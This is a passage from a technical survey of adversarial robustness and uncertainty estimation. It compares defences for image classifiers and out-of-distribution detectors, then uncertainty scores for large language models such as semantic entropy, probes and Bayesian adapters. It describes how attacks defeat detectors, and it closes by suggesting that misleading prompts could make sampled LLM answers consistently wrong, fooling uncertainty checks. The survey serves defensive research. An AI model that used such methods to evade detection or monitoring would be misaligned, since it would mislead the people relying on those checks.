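The formula works equally well with fixed weights and with a distribution over them. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, replace the single worst attack with a distribution over attacks, p(x′ | x, θ), because a defender rarely knows what the attacker will do. Training then maximises

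E_q[ Σᵢ E[ln p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ)] ] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

where the inner average runs over attacked versions x′ᵢ of each example. This is the usual variational objective with attacked pictures in place of the originals. If q allows only one set of weights and the attack distribution only one attack, the worst one, standard adversarial training comes back as a special case.

The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits when the total change has a Euclidean length of at most 2.

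| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| A mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a second neural network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

The gains over the undefended network are large, but all five rows are Bayesian networks, so they can't show whether a Bayesian network benefits more than a deterministic one. The standard version is also a weak baseline, because it trained only on one-step attacks and resisted even those on only 44% of digits. Adding Gaussian noise to the training attacks raised accuracy from 14% to 67%, and the same noise might help a network with fixed weights. The attacks were also fairly mild. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack of length 2 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.07,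 while Feng and colleagues allowed 0.3.

Better accuracy didn't make the remaining errors easy to spot. Under 50-step PGD, the network trained on a mixture of attacks misclassified 30% of the digits and had an average loss of 2.88 nats. If the correct answers contributed little to that loss, the wrong ones averaged over 9 nats. In those cases the network typically gave the true digit a probability of about 0.0001, so it seems to have been confident in its mistakes.

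Arce and colleagues tested uncertainty on a mixture of digits and clothing. The attacker made the digits look uncertain and the clothing look certain, and the system rejected the most uncertain half of the images. Networks trained on mixed or learned attacks kept the highest accuracy at every attack strength. This supports using adversarial training to protect OOD detection, at least on small greyscale images, but the attacker never tried to make wrong answers about digits look certain.

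### A prior network that expects attacks

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) used adversarial training to teach uncertainty directly to a prior network, which is deterministic. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 image of a cat, the target Dirichlet distribution has a parameter of 101 for "cat" and 1 for each of the other nine classes, which gives "cat" an average probability of 0.92. For an attacked image of a cat, the "cat" parameter is only 2 and the average probability is 0.18, so the network should still prefer the right class, but with little evidence.

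The test attack tried to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the prediction but leaves the entropy unchanged. It could change each pixel value by up to 30 out of 255, almost four times the usual limit of 8. Malinin and Gales measured a joint success rate, which combines fooling the classifier with evading the detector and can't exceed 0.5. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the prior network and 0.5 for an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and Monte Carlo dropout versions of both. Dropout's random noise made the attack only marginally harder. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

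The survey's remark about prior networks and dropout is based on this experiment, but there are reasons to doubt how widely the result applies. The detector used mutual information, which depends on the total evidence α₀, but the attack controlled only the class probabilities. An attack on the whole Dirichlet distribution was harder to optimise and was weaker, so the best attack on mutual information itself remains unknown. Training also used only one-step attacks. Still, the result shows that a deterministic network can learn to be uncertain about attacked inputs, and that random passes added little protection in the same test.

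### Keeping disguised inputs out

An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it. Outlier exposure, a standard way to improve OOD detection, trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on each image in a large, unrelated collection. This works well on unaltered images but offers no protection against this attack. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found that the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way fell from 0.988 to 0.003 under attack.

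ATOM applies the min-max idea to the unrelated images, or outliers. It adds an "unfamiliar" class to the network and trains the network to minimise the loss on outliers after an attack has made them look as familiar as possible. The network learns little from easy outliers, so before each round of CIFAR-10 training, ATOM ranks 400,000 outliers from most to least familiar-looking, skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.889 under attack, compared with 0.781 for ACET, an earlier method that attacks randomly chosen outliers.

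In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the published ATOM network with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, about a third of the 8/255 it was trained to withstand. Its AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.086. Networks that learn to give outliers a constant output can have gradients of exactly zero on those inputs, which stops PGD just as numerical overflow did in the early Bayesian experiments. Meinke and colleagues got around this by starting from several altered versions of each picture and adding an attack that needs no gradients. The published CIFAR-10 version of ACET held up much better, with an AUROC of 0.876, but the version they retrained themselves did not.

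A proof doesn't depend on finding the best attack. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for all pictures within ε of a given picture. The units in later layers usually can't all reach their extremes at once, so the limits get looser as the network gets deeper.

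Their method, GOOD, minimises this upper limit for outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, it guaranteed that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value could raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence above 22.7%, where 10% is the lowest possible. With house numbers as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.97 on every unfamiliar dataset tested, and classification accuracy was 96.3%. CIFAR-10 was harder because the outlier collection contained pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made a version, GOOD₈₀, that enforces the limit only on the easiest 80% of outliers.

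ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues proposed, leaves the classifier alone and adds a small second network that estimates the chance p(in | x) that a picture is familiar. The final probability of class y among K classes is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) p(in | x) + (1 − p(in | x))/K

This is the same mixture that Liu and colleagues derived for SNGP. Only the second network needs interval bounds. If no change to the input within ε can raise p(in | x) above 0.2, then confidence among ten classes can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. Because the second network's last layer has only negative weights, confidence also falls to 1/K far from the data in almost every direction. Kristiadi and colleagues had to add a Gaussian process to a Bayesian network to get this result.

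The table compares detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images are house numbers, which the attacker can change by up to 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained all the detectors on the same outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, best attack found | AUROC, proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | none |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
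| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | none |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | none |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD guarantees a minimum AUROC under attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but the guarantee is weak. On CIFAR-100, the proven minimum for images of house numbers was only 0.197, while a detector that assigned scores at random would keep an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, attacks got at least 98.7% of unfamiliar images past ProoD on each of the four main test sets. Very confident familiar images still ranked above the attacked ones, but a threshold low enough to accept nearly all familiar images let the attacked ones in too.

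### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and return the most common label. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other label at most p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

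R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a Gaussian curve.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a dog photograph "dog" 99% of the time. In the worst case, moving the photograph by a distance d reduces that share to Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where 2.33 is Φ⁻¹(0.99). The share stays above one half until d = 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that distance is equivalent to changing all 3,072 values by 2.7/255, so the guarantee doesn't cover the usual attack, which can change each value by up to 8/255.

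We don't know the true share, so we have to estimate it from samples. If all of 100 noisy copies get the label "dog", we can be 99.9% confident only that the share is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. With 10,000 copies that all agree, the radius is about 0.80.

The certificate covers only the winning label, not an uncertainty score. A change of 0.29, half the certified radius, could reduce the share of "dog" labels from 99% to 88%, which might cause the system to reject the picture even though the label stays the same. The certificate also doesn't show whether the picture resembles the training data. A picture of a cactus that gets the label "cat" on 99% of its noisy copies has the same radius of 0.58.

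The network inside can be deterministic, since the randomness is in the input. With unlimited samples, the vote itself would be deterministic as well.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to certify detection itself within a Euclidean radius. The method works with any network design and needs no retraining. Averaged over all the paper's detection measures, it improved on earlier approaches by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

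### Where robust OOD detection stands

Strong attacks still defeat most detectors. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes the best current detectors as highly susceptible to attack. It notes that some resist only attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar, while others resist only attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar.

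Their method, ROSS, needs no retraining. It scores many noisy copies of a picture with an existing detector, where a high score means familiar, and takes the median score m and the typical distance s of the scores from that median. The final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t)(1 + λ/s)

where t is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed. With t = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, a picture with a median of 0.8 gets 1.2 if its scores are stable (s = 0.05) and 0.9 if they vary more (s = 0.2). A picture with a median below 0.6 gets no bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are low and steady.

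Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS achieves AUROCs up to 40 points higher than earlier methods under attacks in both directions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding more noise improved robustness but worsened detection when there was no attack. They argue that ROSS resists gradient-based attacks partly because its calculation uses no gradients. That is a poor reason for confidence, because an attacker can still compute gradients through the noisy copies, as Feng and colleagues did through sampled networks. ROSS also has no proven radius, so its results depend on how strong the tested attacks were.

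Testing now covers more kinds of attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using a single kind of PGD, and averages its results over five attacks and the no-attack case. But an average can hide a failure that a real attacker would exploit. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 in five conditions and 0 in the sixth would still average 0.79.

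### Can random answers beat every fixed classifier?

Randomness might help because the attacker has to guess which classifier will be used. Suppose one alteration of a dog photograph fools classifier A and another fools classifier B, but no alteration within the size limit ε fools both. An attacker can always fool either classifier when it is used alone, but a system that picks A or B with equal probability after the picture arrives is right half the time.

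Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) generalised this in *Randomization matters*, proving that, under mild conditions on the data, a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for two-class problems in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They found that for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well.

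The second result has a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier labels input x "dog". Suppose attacks can lower p to 0.9 for one dog and to 0.6 for another, and raise it to 0.3 for a cat. The random classifier's accuracy under attack is then the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, or about 73%. A fixed classifier can instead label x "dog" whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold. Under attack, the first dog is still classified correctly at 90% of thresholds between 0 and 1, the second at 60% and the cat at 70%, so the average accuracy across thresholds is also about 73%. At least one threshold must be at least as accurate as that average. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 classifies all three animals correctly.

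The two results assume different attackers. Pinot and colleagues' attacker is penalized for altering pictures, while Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues' attacker can make any change within ε without penalty. With a penalty, the attacker's best alteration can differ between thresholds, so the averaging argument no longer works. The comparison also depends on which classifiers are available. The random system beats both A and B, but the fixed classifier that matches it may be one that neither training run would produce.

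With three classes, a classifier that chooses labels at random can be more accurate than any fixed classifier, even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Suppose an attacker has photographs of a cat, a dog and a rabbit, and can turn any two of them into the same ambiguous picture, but not all three. To protect the cat, a fixed classifier must label both of the cat's ambiguous pictures "cat", so the attacker can use those pictures to make it misclassify the dog and the rabbit. It can therefore protect only one of the three photographs. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels for each ambiguous picture is right half the time on each photograph.

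These advantages hold only if the network makes a fresh random draw after the attacker has committed to a picture, and answers from that single draw. Most stochastic networks average many passes, which makes their answer nearly deterministic, so the attacker no longer has to guess the draw. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. An attack that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries.

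### Testing groups of inputs

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs looks attacked. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and compares their features, taken from an ordinary deterministic classifier, with those of recent queries. One statistic measures how widely the features spread, and another measures how they respond to Gaussian noise added to the inputs. To set the alarm threshold, the method pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and records how large the difference gets by chance.

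Earlier tests of this type mainly compared average features and needed large batches. One detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 pictures but only 59% of those with 20. Zhou and colleagues report that their test detected attacks nearly perfectly in batches of ten, with changes of up to 4/255, and remained robust against an adaptive attack. They also tested batches in which only 20% of the pictures were adversarial.

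The statistical guarantee covers false alarms and assumes that clean queries come from the same distribution as the reference set. A new camera or a change of season could trigger the alarm without any attack. Even when the assumption holds, a 5% false-alarm rate on batches of ten means about 5,000 false alarms per million clean queries. The test also doesn't identify which pictures in a batch are adversarial, so it suits an online service under sustained attack better than a car facing one altered road sign. It doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because the theorem's construction needs a detector that can accept or reject a single picture.

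### What each remedy costs

An attack step takes about as much computation as a training step, so adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 11 times as long as ordinary training. The requirements in the table are in addition to those of the network itself.

| Remedy | Added training | Added cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fixed weights | About 10 times the original for a ten-step attack | None |
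| Adversarial training, Bayesian network | The same for each draw of the weights | None beyond the usual repeated passes |
| Adversarially trained prior network | A one-step attack on each batch, plus training on the result | None |
| ATOM | Attacks on half the outliers, plus 400,000 passes per round to select them | None |
| ProoD | 16 hours for the second network on CIFAR, against 4 hours 20 minutes for the classifier | One pass through a small network |
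| Randomised smoothing | Usually training with noisy images | Hundreds to thousands of passes |
| ROSS | None | One pass per noisy copy, for example 25 |
| USAD | None, but needs a clean reference set | Passes on noisy copies, plus a shuffling test per batch |

The 16 hours for ProoD cover 1,000 rounds of training on one GPU, but Meinke and colleagues found that 100 rounds would have been enough. ProoD's second network can also be added to a classifier already trained to resist attacks. Meinke and colleagues added it to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 58.5% of images under attacks of size 8/255. The addition can't change any predicted class, so this accuracy stayed the same. OOD detection improved in all but one comparison, where it fell by 0.1 percentage points.

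## Does the comparison carry over to large language models?

A large language model is usually a deterministic network with a random step added after it. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write each new token, it makes one forward pass that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate step called decoding picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can vary.

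*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of uncertainty: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding. Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks vary the weights, so each prediction comes, in effect, from a different model. Ordinary sampling from a language model varies only the decoding, so ten different answers all come from the same model.

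With only one set of weights, mutual information is zero however much the answers vary, so the spread of the answers has a different meaning here. The spread alone can't show whether the answers vary because the training data is missing information. A model might answer "apple", "mango" and "pear" in three runs when asked to name a fruit, although nothing is missing from its training data. It might also name three different towns when asked where an obscure poet was born, because the training data didn't settle the answer.

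Sampling also has a different purpose in a language model, where a few answers are drawn to estimate a property of one fixed distribution. An image classifier lists the probabilities of all its classes in one pass, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, too many to list. With unlimited draws, the estimate would always be the same.

### Semantic entropy

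*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed semantic entropy, the best-known score based on sampled answers. The score is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one.

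Entropy over exact wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy is calculated over meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether one answer implies the other in the context of the question, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other.
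3. Estimate the probability pₖ of each group and compute −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and ten sampled answers fall into groups of seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy over meanings would be 0. If all ten had been worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether or not they agreed on the city.

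This example uses the discrete version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. The two performed similarly, and the discrete one also works with commercial models that return only text.

AUROC in these experiments measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from correct ones, so the task is closer to selective prediction than to OOD detection. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict errors.

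The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it separated answers that gave the year a television service launched from answers that gave the full date, and so assigned high uncertainty to a correct answer.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem. If a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may answer "Sydney" all ten times, giving a semantic entropy of 0. A deep ensemble fails in the same way when every member confidently classifies a cactus as a cat. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is not meant to detect such errors.

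### Scores from a single answer

The token probabilities of a single answer provide an uncertainty score. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its total probability is 0.36. Perplexity adjusts for length by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities and taking the exponential, which gives 1.41 here. Neither score requires generating more answers, but the 0.5 might reflect a choice between two synonyms rather than doubt about the facts.

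*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this problem without sampling. Before the model is used, the method sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar meanings. When the model writes an answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in the chosen token's cluster. If "TV" has a probability of 0.5 and "television" has 0.4, the method counts the model's confidence at that step as 0.9. It also counts tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows, so "tele" counts towards "television".

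The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on three sets of factual questions. The added time was measured on Natural Questions, relative to producing one answer. Claim Conditioned Probability also uses a single answer, but needs a second model to compare the meanings of alternative tokens.

| Score | Extra answers | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Added time |
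|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.722 | 0.02% |
| Semantic token clustering | 0 | 0.798 | 0.900 | 0.742 | 2% |
| Claim Conditioned Probability | 0 | 0.804 | 0.888 | 0.740 | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.779 | 0.832 | 0.720 | 289% |

Semantic entropy beat perplexity on Natural Questions, lost clearly on TriviaQA and tied on WebQuestions. It took nearly four times as long as generating the answer alone. Almost all of the extra time went into generating answers, and only about 3% into grouping them.

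The small number of samples may explain part of the weak result. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, five sampled answers will all agree about 33% of the time, making the semantic entropy 0, as if the model were certain. Token probabilities don't have this sampling error. Cao and colleagues also asked for short answers, which can vary less in wording than the full sentences in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. But the answers to Natural Questions were short too, so length can't explain why different scores do better on the two datasets.

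The best score also depends on the model. Ou and colleagues tested 16 scores on answers given without written reasoning. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for two small models. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are, without sorting them into groups.

| Score | Based on | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
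|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | One answer | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| P(True) | One answer and a follow-up question | 0.858 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 0.753 | 0.814 |
| Deg | Several answers | 0.757 | 0.836 |

For Qwen3-4B, either of the single-answer scores would be the better choice. For Llama-3.2-3B, P(True) was no better than guessing, and sampling helped greatly. Averaged over all measures for the Qwen and Llama models, Deg and a related score ranked highest, followed by the probability of the whole answer.

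The type of task also matters. With Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy was close to chance on school mathematics problems (0.51) and Python programs (0.47), while P(True) reached 0.64 on both. A model trained to compare ordinary sentences may not detect that two differently written programs do the same thing.

Ou and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have lower uncertainty scores, which recalls the shrinking of epistemic uncertainty in wide networks.

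### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid sampling at prediction time by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. For each training question, they generate one answer by greedy decoding and store the activations at one layer and token. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy and label it "high" or "low". A logistic regression learns to predict this label from the activations h:

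P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe doesn't require questions with known answers, since the labels come from the model's own samples. For Llama-2-7B, h has 4,096 numbers, so using the probe takes about 4,096 multiplications, which is negligible next to a forward pass through 7 billion weights. The probe also works on the last token of the question, though slightly less well. A system could therefore decline a question after a single forward pass, before the model writes anything.

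To check that the probe tracks semantic entropy, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with others trained directly on whether the model's answers were correct. On familiar types of question, the two detected wrong answers about equally well. On question sets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model and answer length. They still didn't match methods that sample ten answers.

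The approach resembles distilling an ensemble into a Dirichlet-output network, but the probe learns to predict how much one model's answers vary rather than how much different models disagree.

Avoiding repeated sampling matters more as outputs get longer. *LProp* (2026), which studies uncertainty in agents that carry out tasks in many steps, still uses semantic entropy and these probes as baselines. In that study, semantic entropy requires ten sampled trajectories, each a full attempt at the task. If one attempt takes five minutes, ten take 50 minutes of computation, although they can run in parallel.

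### Putting the uncertainty in an adapter

Estimating epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense requires different weights, not just different words. A distribution over billions of weights is impractical, so researchers usually put one over an adapter, a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer's original weights W₀ stay fixed, and training changes only two narrow matrices:

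W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a scaling constant. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

With fixed A and B, the adapted network is deterministic. There are several ways to replace them with a distribution or a set:

- Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter and then fits a Gaussian around it with the Laplace approximation. As *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, it makes the curvature manageable by building it from one matrix for a layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For the matrix A above, this reduces about 1.07 billion entries to 16.8 million.
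- BLoB, a variational method, learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning.
- Training-Free Bayesianization adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, with one overall noise level. It searches for the highest level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance, so the size of the uncertainty depends partly on that tolerance.
- An ensemble trains several adapters from different random seeds. They share W₀, so they take up little storage, but each needs its own pass through the whole model.

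Mutual information is meaningful again for these methods because the predictions come from different weights. But it measures only the uncertainty about the adapter weights that remains after fine-tuning. Every sampled adapter uses the same pretrained weights W₀, so an error from the original training, such as the wrong capital for Australia, may remain in all the predictions.

### What do Bayesian adapters gain?

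Ordinary adapters can be badly overconfident, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Winogrande, a set of language puzzles with two possible answers. With a small training set, an ordinary adapter raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but it also raised the loss on test questions from 1.66 to 2.61 nats. Giving each answer a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of only 0.69 nats, so the adapter must have been extremely confident in many of its mistakes.

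Temperature scaling can correct much of this without any randomness. A high enough temperature makes the two probabilities nearly equal, which alone would bring the loss down to about 0.69, and a well-chosen temperature should lower it further. An uncorrected adapter is therefore a very weak baseline for a Bayesian one.

Samplawski and colleagues found that a temperature-scaled adapter was often competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization on the usual benchmarks. They point out that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on many of these benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases the Bayesian method mostly uses a lot of computation to calibrate a model that could already do the task. On Winogrande, the differences between the methods shrank as the training set grew, so any advantage of a Bayesian adapter should be greatest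 when examples are scarce.

The Bayesian methods averaged ten samples per prediction, and because the adapters sit in every attention layer, each sample needs a new pass through most of the model. Temperature scaling needs only one pass, and a Bayesian last layer would need only that layer rerun for each sample.

Results on unfamiliar questions are mixed. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on other multiple-choice questions. With four samples, its method was more accurate than an ordinary adapter on the original questions (81.6% compared with 77.7%) and on five of six unfamiliar sets. The exception was engineering, where it scored 37.5% compared with 41.2%. Differences of this size may not mean much. The temperature-scaled adapter scored 44.4% on engineering, 3.2 points above the ordinary one, and since temperature scaling can't change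 which answer is most likely, that gap presumably comes from variation between runs.

The Bayesian adapter was also less well calibrated on less familiar questions. Its expected calibration error was 5.7 percentage points on the original questions and between 11 and 20 on computer science, engineering, law and health. On law, its loss was 1.42 nats, slightly worse than the 1.39 from giving four answers equal probability.

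These tests show how well a model answers unfamiliar questions, not whether its uncertainty score identifies them as unfamiliar. According to Samplawski and colleagues, nearly all work on Bayesian adapters has followed a protocol that measures accuracy, calibration error and loss. There is therefore much less evidence for adapters as OOD detectors than as a calibration method.

### Unfamiliar questions and misleading prompts

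"Out-of-distribution" is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. The original training text may cover almost any topic, and outsiders often can't check what it contains. Most studies therefore use the term for questions that differ from those used to train a probe or an adapter.

By that definition, semantic entropy has an advantage because it needs no training examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier based on activations got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Kossen and colleagues saw the same weakness in probes trained to predict correctness, and less of it in probes trained to predict semantic entropy. But the unfamiliar datasets in both studies were standard collections of trivia, science and search questions, which are a milder test than a topic absent from the model's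 original training.

There is little evidence on deliberately misleading prompts. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* warns that a model can produce a confident, low-entropy answer that is invalid. It cites work by Yao and colleagues that treats hallucination as an adversarial process. These points are a reason to doubt entropy as a defence, but they don't show how often it fails.

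Semantic entropy falls when the sampled answers agree, whether or not they are true. In the experiment with added passages, accurate information made the answers more consistent. A false passage could do the same if the model relied on it in every sample, and both semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict it might then indicate low uncertainty. Attacks on Bayesian image classifiers similarly produced wrong predictions with low uncertainty. A convincing test for language models would use prompts designed to make the sampled answers both wrong and consistent.
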